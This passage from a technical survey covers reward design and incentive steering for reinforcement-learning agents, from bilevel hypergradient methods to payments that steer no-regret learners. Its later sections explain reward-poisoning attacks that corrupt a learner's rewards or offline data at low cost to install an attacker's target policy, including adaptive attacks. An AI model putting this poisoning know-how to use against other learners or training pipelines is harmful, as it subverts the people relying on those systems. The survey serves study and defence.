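$$\nabla^2_{x\theta}J+\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}\,\nabla^2_\theta J=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=-\nabla^2_{x\theta}J\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta J\big)^{-1}.$$

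The Hessian $\nabla^2_\theta J$ describes how sharply the agent's return curves around its peak. When the peak is sharper, a given change in rewards moves the best policy less.

For example, suppose an agent chooses once between going left for a reward of 4 and going right for a reward of $x$, which is originally 0. It maximizes its expected reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of randomness. This is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that picks both actions equally often. If $p$ is the probability of going right, the Hessian is $-\beta/(p(1-p))$ and the mixed derivative is 1, so

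$$\frac{dp}{dx}=\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$ and $x=4$, the agent goes right half of the time, and raising $x$ by 0.01 raises that probability by 0.005.

In the algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues, the agent trains for a number of steps on the current rewards, the designer updates $x$ once using the hypergradient at the resulting policy, and the cycle repeats. The Hessian makes this computationally demanding, since a policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries.

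Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the hypergradient over $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/T$. The search therefore approaches a stationary point, where the hypergradient is zero. The proof assumes that the designer can compute all derivatives exactly, that the agent's best policy is unique, and that the Hessian is never close to singular. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which any policy with a small gradient is close to optimal, so the agent cannot get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal.

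Chakraborty and colleagues applied the method to learning rewards from preferences. Changing the rewards changes the agent's behaviour, and so changes which examples of behaviour people compare. Earlier methods ignored this effect. In simulated robot tasks such as walking and opening a door, where a program made the comparisons instead of people, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

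### Penalizing a policy that the agent would not choose

An agent's return can have several peaks or flat regions, and then the Hessian may have no inverse. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid the Hessian by searching over rewards and policies together. They add a penalty for the amount by which the policy falls short of the agent's best:

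$$\min_{x,\theta}\ f(x,\theta)+\lambda\Big[\max_{\theta'}J(x,\theta')-J(x,\theta)\Big].$$

The bracket is zero exactly when the policy is optimal for the agent. If $f$ always lies between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, setting $\lambda$ to at least $C/\delta$ guarantees that the return of the solution's policy is within $\delta$ of the agent's best return. For $C=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, this means a $\lambda$ of at least 100. A second version of the penalty compares actions by their optimal Q-values in each state. Its $\lambda$ only has to grow as $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, but it requires a regularized agent and a table of action probabilities.

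When only the rewards depend on $x$, the gradient of the bracket is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^*(x)}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_x(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If $x$ lists every reward separately, the two terms are discounted counts of how often each policy takes each action. To shrink the penalty, the search raises rewards where the designer's candidate policy goes and lowers them where the agent's best policy goes. The search needs no second derivatives, but it must approximately solve the agent's problem again at every step.

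Shen and colleagues prove that their method converges to a stationary point of the penalized problem when there are finitely many states and actions. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the penalty weight $\lambda$, because a stronger penalty requires smaller steps. Their bound on the agent's shortfall applies to minima of the penalized problem, and a stationary point need not be a minimum.

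The method was also tested on three Atari games, where it learned rewards from a small number of comparisons based on the true score. In BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, it did better than an earlier preference-learning method and came close to an agent trained on the true score. In Seaquest, the two preference-learning methods ended up about equal.

### Estimating the response by watching the agent

If the agent's objective includes entropy, its best policy is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, and the designer can differentiate this formula directly. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, use the result:

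$$\frac{d\pi^*(a\mid s)}{dx}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi^*(a\mid s)\,\Big[\partial_xQ(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi^*(a'\mid s)\,\partial_xQ(s,a')\Big].$$

In the choice between left and right, $\partial_xQ$ is 1 for right and 0 for left, which again gives $p(1-p)/\beta$. For longer tasks, when only the rewards change, $\partial_xQ(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of $\nabla r_x$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The change in the policy adds no term to this derivative, because a small departure from an optimal policy has almost no effect on the agent's return.

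The designer can therefore estimate the hypergradient by watching the agent act and adding up the derivatives of the rewards. The designer doesn't need to know how the agent learns, as long as the agent's policy ends up close enough to optimal. These estimates are noisy, which slows the search. The expected squared hypergradient falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

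Thoma and colleagues used the method to set an income tax and three sales taxes in a simulated economy. Two types of household used deep Q-learning to decide how much to work and what to buy. Social welfare rose by about 25%. A search that only compared the welfare produced by slightly different tax rates eventually did equally well but took longer.

### Fewer samples and weaker assumptions

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends this approach to continuous states and actions. It treats $\nabla r_x$ as a reward so that an ordinary value-learning algorithm can estimate $\partial_xQ$. The method brings the average squared hypergradient down to about $\epsilon$ with a number of samples that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$, while the best earlier bound grew as $1/\epsilon^3$. If the neural networks cannot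 represent the agent's ideal policy or its values, some error remains however much data the designer collects. The proof still assumes the PL condition for the agent's problem.

That assumption can fail. In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) construct a counterexample in which probabilities change smoothly and every action has a positive probability, yet the gradient is zero at a suboptimal policy. They replace the assumption with a strong KL penalty, which gives the agent's problem a single peak in a region around the reference policy.

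Their algorithm keeps track of two policies. One, $\theta_0$, is the agent's best policy in that region. The other, $\theta_c$, would be best if the agent also gave a small weight $c$ to reducing the designer's loss. The hypergradient is then approximately

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac1c\Big[\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(x,\theta_0)-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}(x,\theta_c)\Big],$$

which is also what Shen and colleagues' penalty gives with $\lambda=1/c$. Dividing by a small $c$ would magnify random errors, so the algorithm evaluates both policies on the same sampled trajectories, and most of the errors cancel out. It updates rewards, policies and value estimates together instead of solving the agent's problem afresh each time.

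This method also needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples when states are continuous and the number of actions is finite. On a simulated walking robot, it achieved higher average returns over five training runs than an adapted version of an earlier method. But the guarantee covers only agents that a strong penalty keeps close to their reference policy, and a designer may want a much larger change in behaviour.

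Agents without such a penalty may have several equally good policies, or may switch suddenly between policies as the rewards change. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) therefore defines the designer's loss by the policy that a fixed learning algorithm returns. The method randomizes the rewards during training without changing their averages. For example, a reward of 0.3 could become 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The parameters $x$ then affect training only through known probabilities, so the designer can estimate the gradient without differentiating through the learning process. The bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\delta^6$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error in the agent's training, so halving $\delta$ multiplies the bound by 64.

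### When the search never leaves the original rewards

A stationary point can be far from the best solution. In the choice between left and right, suppose the designer gains 1 if the agent goes right and pays 0.1 for each unit of $x$, which cannot be negative, so the net gain is $p-0.1x$. At the original rewards, with $\beta=0.5$, the agent goes right only 0.03% of the time. A small increase in $x$ raises $p$ by 0.0007 per unit, far less than the cost of 0.1, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. The best choice is $x\approx5.4$, where the agent goes right 95% of the time and the net gain is 0.40.

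Thoma and colleagues encountered the same problem in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent has to reach one of two goals, chosen at random. The designer wants it to pass through a marked square and can attach a penalty of up to 0.2 to its actions, but tries to keep the total size of the penalties small. The shortest route to one goal already goes through the right room. For the other goal, the designer has to block the shortest route, which small penalties can't do.

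In one setting, Thoma and colleagues' method scored 0.91, using all the available penalties and redirecting the agent for both goals. A method that computes exact gradients scored 0.58, and one that only compares outcomes scored 0.59. They used 38% and 26% of the available penalties, respectively, and neglected the harder goal. Thoma and colleagues suggest that noise in the gradient estimates helped their method escape that solution. But noise doesn't reliably help, since their method was far ahead in only two of the nine settings they tried. In the other seven, the exact method did about as well or better, by up to 0.12.

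Gradient methods can get stuck in false minima, which the convex program doesn't have. Running the search from several starting points may find a lower-cost solution, but can't prove that its cost is the lowest. The convex program also guarantees a margin in every state, which none of the gradient methods does. In a large environment, the designer can only check the agent's behaviour in a sample of states.

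### Do these methods minimize the modification cost?

The four-room experiment comes closest to this problem. Every change is a penalty, so the designer's cost is the sum of the absolute changes. However, the designer weighs this cost against visits to the marked square instead of requiring a particular policy, and the building is small enough to describe in a table.

None of the larger experiments includes a cost for changing the rewards. The robot and Atari experiments fit rewards to people's preferences, and the tax experiment maximizes welfare. Chakraborty and colleagues' general objective can include a term that depends on the reward parameters, but their preference-learning objective omits it. Shen and colleagues include a cost when they describe incentive design but drop it from their experiment, which has only ten states and caps each bonus at 0.2. Similarly, *A Unified Framework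 for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bilevel method that tunes shaping rewards to maximize the true reward.

Other work includes costs or payments but has a different aim or a simpler agent. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) includes a cost term in its objective, but uses incentives to make two types of agent behave differently so that an observer can tell them apart. *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026) studies payments in a system with continuous states, but its agent considers only immediate costs and payments.

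Adding a modification cost to $f$ would be easy, since all of these methods can handle a differentiable term such as the average squared change in reward. Choosing which states to average over is harder. If the designer averages over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there, penalties that the agent avoids add almost nothing to this cost, as when the designer counts only payments. If the designer averages over all possible states, most of the measured cost may come from states that the agent would never reach.

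## What changes when several agents respond to the rewards?

When several agents share an environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual substitute for an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. A designer who wants a particular joint policy has to make it an equilibrium, and preferably the only one, because the agents might otherwise settle on another.

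*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2004) gives an example in which two agents each choose a fast or a slow service provider. If both choose the same provider, each gets half the payoff of using it alone. The table lists agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

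This game has two equilibria without randomization, one for each way of splitting the agents between the providers. Each agent prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the fast provider, but if both choose that provider, each gets only 3.

### Promises that never come due

Suppose the designer wants agent 1 to choose fast and agent 2 to choose slow. The designer promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose fast, and to pay agent 2 10 if both choose slow. Fast is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, because it yields 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 chooses fast, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 chooses slow. Slow is likewise better for agent 2, yielding 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 chooses fast, and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 chooses slow. Agent 1 therefore chooses fast and agent 2 chooses slow, and the designer pays nothing because both payments required the agents to make the same choice.

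This would not work with a single agent, because it collects any bonus for the target action whenever it takes that action. With two agents, the designer can offer each one a bonus that applies only if the other does not take its target action. When both have this offer, both take their target actions and neither collects the bonus.

Monderer and Tennenholtz call a set of promises a k-implementation if the designer never has to pay more than $k$ in total, provided that no agent takes a dominated action, meaning one that another action always matches and sometimes beats. Let $z$ be the target outcome, $U_i$ the payoff of agent $i$, and $z_{-i}$ the target actions of the others. The lowest possible $k$ is

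$$k(z)=\sum_i\ \max_{x_i}\big[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z)\big],$$

which adds up what each agent could gain by deviating alone. It is zero exactly when the target is already an equilibrium. In the example, making both agents choose fast costs 2, because each could gain 1 by switching, and making both choose slow costs 8.

The agents have to trust the promises, and the designer has to observe their actions. The formula also ignores deviations that agents agree on together, which can make a promise too large even if it costs nothing in equilibrium. With promises of 10, agent 1 could offer agent 2 a bribe of 2 to choose fast as well. Agent 1 would end up with 11 instead of 6, agent 2 with 5 instead of 4, and the designer would have to pay 10. Smaller promises of 1.5 to agent 1 and 4.5 to agent 2 prevent this. They still make the target actions dominant, and no joint deviation gives the two agents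 more than the total of 10 they get from those actions.

As in the single-agent problem, accepting several outcomes makes the search harder. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given $k$ is enough to keep the agents within a chosen set of outcomes.

### Making a mixed equilibrium the only one

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always makes the same choice is easy to beat, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose at random. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies designers who want a particular equilibrium of this kind, called a mixed equilibrium. The games last $H$ steps and have two agents, one of which gains what the other loses. The designer may raise or lower any payoff within the limits $-b$ and $b$, and looks for the smallest change that makes the target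 the only equilibrium in every state at every step. The designer can also require the game's value, agent 1's expected total payoff, to lie in a given range.

Wu and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for the target to be the only equilibrium. In each state, all the actions that an agent's target policy sometimes takes must have the same Q-value against the other agent's target policy, and all the actions it never takes must have a worse one. A matrix built from the Q-values must also be invertible, which rules out other mixtures of the same actions.

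A suitable change exists if and only if both agents randomize over the same number of actions in each state and the permitted range includes a value strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$. To see why the numbers must match, suppose agent 1 randomizes over two actions while agent 2 always takes the same one. Agent 1's two actions must then be equally good. Agent 2 strictly prefers its action, so it will keep taking that action if agent 1 changes its mixture slightly. The new mixture is therefore another equilibrium.

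With one agent, the designer could replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with the target action. The same approach works with several agents because the target probabilities are known and the conditions on Q-values are linear in the unknown rewards. Only the invertibility condition is not convex. Wu and colleagues leave it out, solve the remaining convex program, and then add a small random multiple of a generalized rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the target and whose value is zero. This preserves the other conditions and makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. The cost approaches the minimum as the margins and the random change shrink. Solving a game with 512 actions per agent, or about 262,000 payoffs, took roughly 10 seconds on a laptop.

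One example is a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors with fire and water. In equilibrium, agents choose fire and water each a third of the time and the other three actions each a ninth of the time, which is hard for people to work out. Raising the stakes from 1 to 3 when fire meets water makes it optimal to choose all five equally often. This changes two payoffs by 2 each, for a total of 4, whereas switching to a known five-action game with the same equilibrium would change the payoffs by a total of 8.

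That total counts every edited payoff once. If the designer instead pays for the change each time the agents play, a deterministic target can cost nothing, because the designer can leave the target's payoffs alone and make each agent's alternatives worse (an off-target modification).

The program relies on one agent's gain being the other's loss. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a gradient method for a broader class of problems. The method needs no second derivatives and allows each agent to have several best policies, but it converges to a stationary point, so it does not guarantee the smallest change to the rewards.

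### Poisoning the data of several learners

An attacker who edits recorded rewards may not know how the learners will choose among equilibria. Wu, McMahan and colleagues avoid this problem in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by making each target action better than every alternative by a margin, whatever the other agents do. The attacker then only has to assume that learners avoid dominated actions. An attacker who wants to minimize the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards can find the best attack with a linear program. The linear program also covers learners that allow for uncertainty in their estimates, provided that every combination of actions appears often enough in the data.

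Attacking each learner separately can change rewards unnecessarily. In one example, an agent's target action earns 3 if the other agent also takes its target action and 1 if not, while the alternative earns 2 and 0 in the same two cases. The target action is therefore already better by 1 whatever the other agent does. But suppose the other agent took its target action in only 10% of the records of this agent's target action, and in 90% of the records of the alternative. The averages are then 1.2 for the target and 1.8 for the alternative. An attacker who looked only at this agent's own actions would conclude that the target was worse and change the rewards, though no change is needed.

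Dominance can require many reward changes when there are many agents, because it must hold against every combination of the others' actions. With $n$ agents and $A$ actions each, there are $nA^{n-1}$ cases in each state. Ten agents with two actions each give 5,120 cases, and 20 agents give more than 10 million. Wu and colleagues construct data sets in which the attacker has to change rewards in every case. An equilibrium only requires each agent's target action to be best when the others take their target actions. That means 10 comparisons for the ten agents, but the learners may not choose that equilibrium.

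Some attackers cannot change rewards but control another agent. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether such an attacker can induce a given policy. In their example, the victim earns 1 for matching its peer's choice of *a* or *b*, and $r < 1$ for doing nothing. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing, but can at best make the peer choose at random, so that matching earns 0.5 on average. The attack therefore works only if $r$ is at least 0.5 plus the margin. An attacker who could change rewards would raise $r$ above 1.

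### Agents that learn while they play

Agents may also learn by playing the changed game repeatedly. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) considers no-regret learners, each of which compares its results with those of the best single action in hindsight. A change adds to the designer's cost only when the agents play an outcome whose payoffs have changed. The paper's solution leaves the target outcome's payoffs unchanged and makes each agent's target action strictly dominant.

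In the prisoner's dilemma example, two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. Each loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both betray. If only one betrays, that prisoner loses 1 and the other loses 5. To make both stay silent, the designer changes the losses for a lone betrayal to 2.5 for the betrayer and 1.5 for the other prisoner. A prisoner now loses at least 0.5 more by betraying than by staying silent, whatever the other does, so each betrayal adds at least 0.5 to that prisoner's regret. If regret grows as $T^\alpha$ over $T$ rounds, the number of betrayals and the designer's total cost grow no faster than $T^\alpha$. With EXP3.P, a standard no-regret algorithm, both grow no faster than $\sqrt T$.

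If the target already gives an agent the worst payoff the game allows, the designer cannot make any alternative worse. In that case, Ma, Wu and Zhu begin with a game in which the target has higher payoffs, and gradually return them to their original values. The bound on the total cost becomes $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ for EXP3.P. They tested this on rock-paper-scissors, where the target was for one agent to always choose rock and the other to always choose paper.

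| Rounds | Prisoner's dilemma: target played | Cost per round | Rock-paper-scissors: target played | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 0.71 | 34% | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 94% | 0.28 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 98% | 0.09 | 76% | 0.73 |
| 10 million | 99% | 0.03 | 88% | 0.40 |

The cost per round falls towards zero because the designer can punish as well as reward. With payments alone, keeping both prisoners silent would cost about 2 per round forever, since each could gain 1 by betraying a silent partner.

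### Steering with payments alone

If the target is already an equilibrium, added rewards alone can be enough to steer agents to it. In the stag hunt, two agents each choose to hunt or gather. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which a hunter earns 5 with a partner and 0 alone, while a gatherer earns 4 if the other agent hunts and 2 if it gathers. Both hunting and both gathering are equilibria. Agents earn more when both hunt than when both gather, but an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to hunt or gather expects 2.5 from hunting and 3 from gathering. Learners therefore often end up gathering.

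*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no fixed total budget is always enough to steer no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium, however many rounds the designer has. A no-regret learner's regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so learners can ignore any fixed sum and stay in a different equilibrium. But the designer can still steer them with payments whose average per round goes to zero.

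For games in which each agent makes a single choice and earns between 0 and 1, their method pays an agent a small bonus $\alpha$ for its target action, plus 1 if another agent deviates. The target action is then better than any other by at least $\alpha$. If average regret is $\epsilon$, agents deviate in at most about $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the rounds, and the average payment is at most about

$$\alpha+\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha},$$

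leaving out factors that depend on the number of agents. Setting $\alpha=\sqrt{\epsilon}$ makes this smallest. With total regret of $\sqrt T$, $\epsilon$ is $1/\sqrt T$, which gives the first row below.

| What the designer knows | Average payment | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| The target and the agents' full policies | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |
| The target and only what happens in play | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{7/8}$ |
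| The agents' full policies, but not which equilibrium is best | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{5/6}$ |

The second row matters for games with several moves, where the designer may never see what an agent would have done in a situation that did not arise. Steering can then require individual payments that grow with $T$.

These are upper bounds, and some games require smaller payments. In the stag hunt, promising 2.5 to anyone who hunts alone makes hunting better by at least 0.5, without any bonus for hunting together. Total payments then grow no faster than $\sqrt T$, by the same reasoning as for the prisoner's dilemma.

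Mixed equilibria, in which agents randomize, are harder to reach with vanishing payments. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a game in which two agents each earn 1 if their actions match and lose 1 otherwise, and the designer wants them to choose at random. The agents can always match instead, and vanishing payments cannot stop them. Wu and colleagues could install mixed equilibria because their designer changes the payoffs permanently. A designer limited to vanishing payments must also privately recommend an action to each agent. Following the recommendations is a single, predictable policy even though the recommendations are random, so the designer can steer agents to it as before.

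### Unknown preferences and unknown learning rules

These steering methods require the designer to know the agents' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the designer can learn these payoffs to any desired precision from the agents' responses to payments. The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game, whichever no-regret algorithms the agents use. The designer can then steer the agents to a chosen equilibrium.

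*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes a similar search that requires observing only the actions agents take. For a single agent, the designer looks for the lowest payment that makes a given action as good as the agent's favourite, and keeps a range that must contain this threshold. Testing a payment very close to the threshold is uninformative because the agent is nearly indifferent. The designer therefore tests two payments, one on each side of the middle of the range, so that at least one is a safe distance from the threshold.

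In some settings, the designer's net payment can be zero. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) design transfers between agents that always sum to zero and make the socially best outcome the only equilibrium. The designer learns the agents' preferences by adding random variations to the incentives, then phases out the variations. For very large populations, *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) proves that total steering costs grow more slowly than the number of rounds if the agents have no rewards of their own. If the agents have their own rewards and the designer doesn't know them, the guarantee is only relative to a baseline strategy.

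Huang and colleagues drop the no-regret assumption, because people often respond mainly to recent experience. Their agents update their policies using only the current policies and rewards. For a common family of such learning rules, the designer can bring the agents as close as desired to a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$, given enough time and large enough payments. The payments make the advantage of each action roughly proportional to $\log(\pi^{\dagger}/\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the current policy. The same expression gave the rewards for agents held close to a reference policy.

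A designer who has only a list of possible learning rules can still steer the agents if their early responses reveal which rule is correct and steering from that point is still possible in the time left. Huang and colleagues tested this on the stag hunt with 500 updates and two possible average learning rates, 0.7 and 1.0. A run counted as a success if it ended within 0.01 of the best total payoff.

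| Steering strategy | Slow learners: success | Payments | Fast learners: success | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to the observed responses | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A strategy that assumes the agents learn slowly is safe but wastes money if they learn fast, while one that assumes they learn fast usually fails if they learn slowly. The adaptive strategy avoids most of the waste but is less reliable with slow learners. In theory, improving an optimal adaptive strategy for one learning rule makes it worse for another rule or on the other goal, but this optimality does not limit the total payment.

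In another experiment, some of the ten agents learned more slowly when payments were high, which could earn them more in total. The designer could not identify these agents with small payments alone. Huang and colleagues trained an exploration strategy that identified them almost perfectly within 30 updates, whereas randomly varying the payments took more than 300. However, the designer knew the possible thresholds at which an agent would slow down, and the agents did not choose their thresholds strategically.

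## How does the same problem describe an attack on a learner?

An attacker targeting a planner or a batch learner solves the same convex program as a teacher. The attacker changes the rewards once, and the cost is the size of that change.

The attacker's problem changes when the agent learns gradually by trying actions and seeing what rewards they earn. The attacker can replace each reward before the agent sees it. The agent may never settle on one policy, so the attacker can only hope that it rarely departs from the target. Each altered reward also adds to the total cost of the attack.

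### Counting mistakes and altered rewards

Rakhsha and colleagues measure the result of such an attack by two averages over the first $T$ steps. For an attack on rewards alone, with the sum of absolute changes as the cost, they are

$$\text{AvgMiss}(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\big[a_t\neq\pi^{\dagger}(s_t)\big],\qquad \text{AvgCost}(T)=\frac1T\sum_{t}\big|R_t(s_t,a_t)-\bar R(s_t,a_t)\big|.$$

The first is the share of steps in which the agent departs from the target policy. The second is the average change per step, where $R_t$ is the reward function that the attacker uses at step $t$.

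In the two-state example, the smallest change in the Euclidean norm raises the reward for moving by 1 and lowers the reward for staying by 1. This is a good solution against a planner, but against a learner the attacker has to alter a reward at every step, whatever the agent does, so the average cost per step is always 1. If the attacker instead lowers the reward for staying by 2 and leaves the reward for moving alone, the cost is 2 when the agent stays and 0 when it moves. The average cost is then below 1 when the agent stays in fewer than half of its steps.

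The second attack, an off-target modification, can be solved separately for each unwanted action in each state. State values under the target policy stay fixed, so lowering the reward for one unwanted action changes no other Q-value. Each unwanted action needs a minimum reduction in reward, and any larger reduction also works.

The problem still splits up if the attacker also changes transitions, although this is less obvious. A margin of $\varepsilon$ in the overall score requires a Q-value margin of $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$, and the occupancy $\mu(s)$ of a policy that deviates in $s$ depends on the transitions the attacker is choosing. For an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward, however, $1/\mu(s)$ is the average time between visits to $s$. After deviating, the agent follows the target policy until it returns to $s$, and the attacker does not change those transitions. The return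 time is therefore a sum of known travel times weighted by the new transition probabilities, so the constraint is linear.

### Why a good learner is cheap to attack

An agent's regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. Under the altered rewards of the two-state example, moving earns 0 and staying earns −1, so the agent's regret is the number of times it has stayed. If regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the agent stays 100 times in the first 10,000 steps, which costs the attacker 200, or 0.02 per step. After a million steps, the agent has stayed 1,000 times and the average cost is 0.002 per step.

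Rakhsha and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximize average reward. By their formula for the gap between the target policy and its neighbours, every departure from the target loses at least $\varepsilon/\mu_{\max}$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest occupancy that any neighbour gives to the state in which it deviates. These losses add up to the agent's regret, apart from a correction for the values of the first and last states. Dividing the total by the smallest possible loss gives

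$$\mathbb{E}[\text{AvgMiss}(T)]\ \le\ \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon\,T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]+2\max_s|V(s)|\Big).$$

The average cost is at most this bound multiplied by the largest change to any single reward. For discounted agents, the proof uses the number of steps in which the agent takes an action that no policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best would take. Only the target policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under the altered rewards, so this number includes every step in which the agent departs from the target.

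Both averages therefore go to zero for any no-regret learner, and the attacker does not have to know which algorithm the learner uses. The total cost keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of steps. Ma, Wu and Zhu use the same reasoning to redesign games. A better learner is easier to attack, since halving its regret roughly halves the bound. The learner's performance guarantee still holds, but only for the rewards that the attacker reports.

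### Two learners under attack

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attack on the four-state chain, where the target policy is to always go right, and on a navigation task with nine states and two actions in each. The attacker required a score margin of 0.1. It changed rewards and transitions together, so the results do not show how large the changes would have been with rewards alone. The researchers attacked one learner that used UCRL, a no-regret algorithm for average reward, and another that used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant exploration rate.

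In both environments, the off-target attack made both learners follow the target policy most of the time at a low cost. The unrestricted attack's total cost grew in proportion to time. Against a planner, the off-target attack had the higher cost because it needed much larger changes.

With UCRL, the average mismatch and average cost kept falling. With Q-learning, they fell at first and then levelled off, because an agent that explores at a constant rate keeps making mistakes. Suppose the agent in the two-state example picks an action at random in 0.1% of its steps. Half of these picks are to stay, so even after it has learned the target policy, it stays once in 2,000 steps, and the attacker's average cost remains 0.001 per step.

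### Reacting to what the learner currently believes

So far, the attacker has used one fixed set of altered rewards throughout. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who can also see the Q-table of a Q-learning agent, its current estimate of every Q-value, and can adjust each reward accordingly. No reward may change by more than a fixed limit. Within that limit, size does not matter, and the attacker only wants to minimize the number of steps before the agent has the right preferences in certain target states. (If the limit is too low, no attack can succeed.)

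An attack with fixed rewards can be slow because the rewards may keep the agent away from states where it still has something to learn. In the paper's main example, five states form a chain, each move gives a reward of −0.1, and the right end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to go left everywhere. An agent that already prefers left and acts at random 10% of the time goes right in only 5% of its steps. The chance that it goes right four times in a row is about 1 in 160,000, and each further step makes that chance 20 times smaller. The time needed to visit every state can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the chain, and so does the bound for the non-adaptive attack.

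An adaptive attacker can first make it attractive to travel to the most distant target state, teach the target action there, and then turn to the next most distant. Zhang and colleagues design the order so that the attacker never has to teach the same state twice. With $k$ target states, the expected number of steps before the attack succeeds is at most

$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-\nu}+\frac{|A|}{1-\nu}\Big(\frac{|A|}{\nu}\Big)^{k}D.$$

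Here $\nu$ is the agent's exploration rate, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode, and $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. On grids, $D$ grows no faster than the square of the number of states. The whole bound is then polynomial in the number of states if $H$ is at most proportional to that number and $k$ grows no faster than its logarithm.

That condition matters because, with two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20. A target policy that specifies an action in every state makes the bound exponential again. The limit on the size of the attacker's changes must also be high enough that it never restricts the attack.

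In the five-state chain, the non-adaptive attack left the agent with the wrong preferences for 9,430 of 100,000 steps on average, and the adaptive attack for only 30. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of adapting, because the non-adaptive attack could change a reward by at most 0.2, while the adaptive attack could change it by up to 1, which is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to search for better attacks and compared them under equal limits. With a limit of 1, the best adaptive attack needed 13 steps, while non-adaptive attacks remained slow. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

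The clearest evidence comes from chains of three to twelve states with a limit of 2 for every attack. The best non-adaptive attack that the search found took time roughly exponential in the number of states, while adaptive attacks took time proportional to it. On two longer chains and a 10 × 10 grid, a search from scratch never found an attack that achieved all the target actions. The search succeeded when it started from the hand-designed attack, and for one target policy on the grid it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to 500.

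### Attackers who know neither learner nor environment

Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that the attacker knows the rewards and transitions. Their example is a seller on a shopping platform who knows little about how the market or the ranking algorithm works and posts fake purchases and reviews to promote a product. In their method, U2, the attacker faces many learners that enter the same environment one after another, and sees only their states, actions and rewards.

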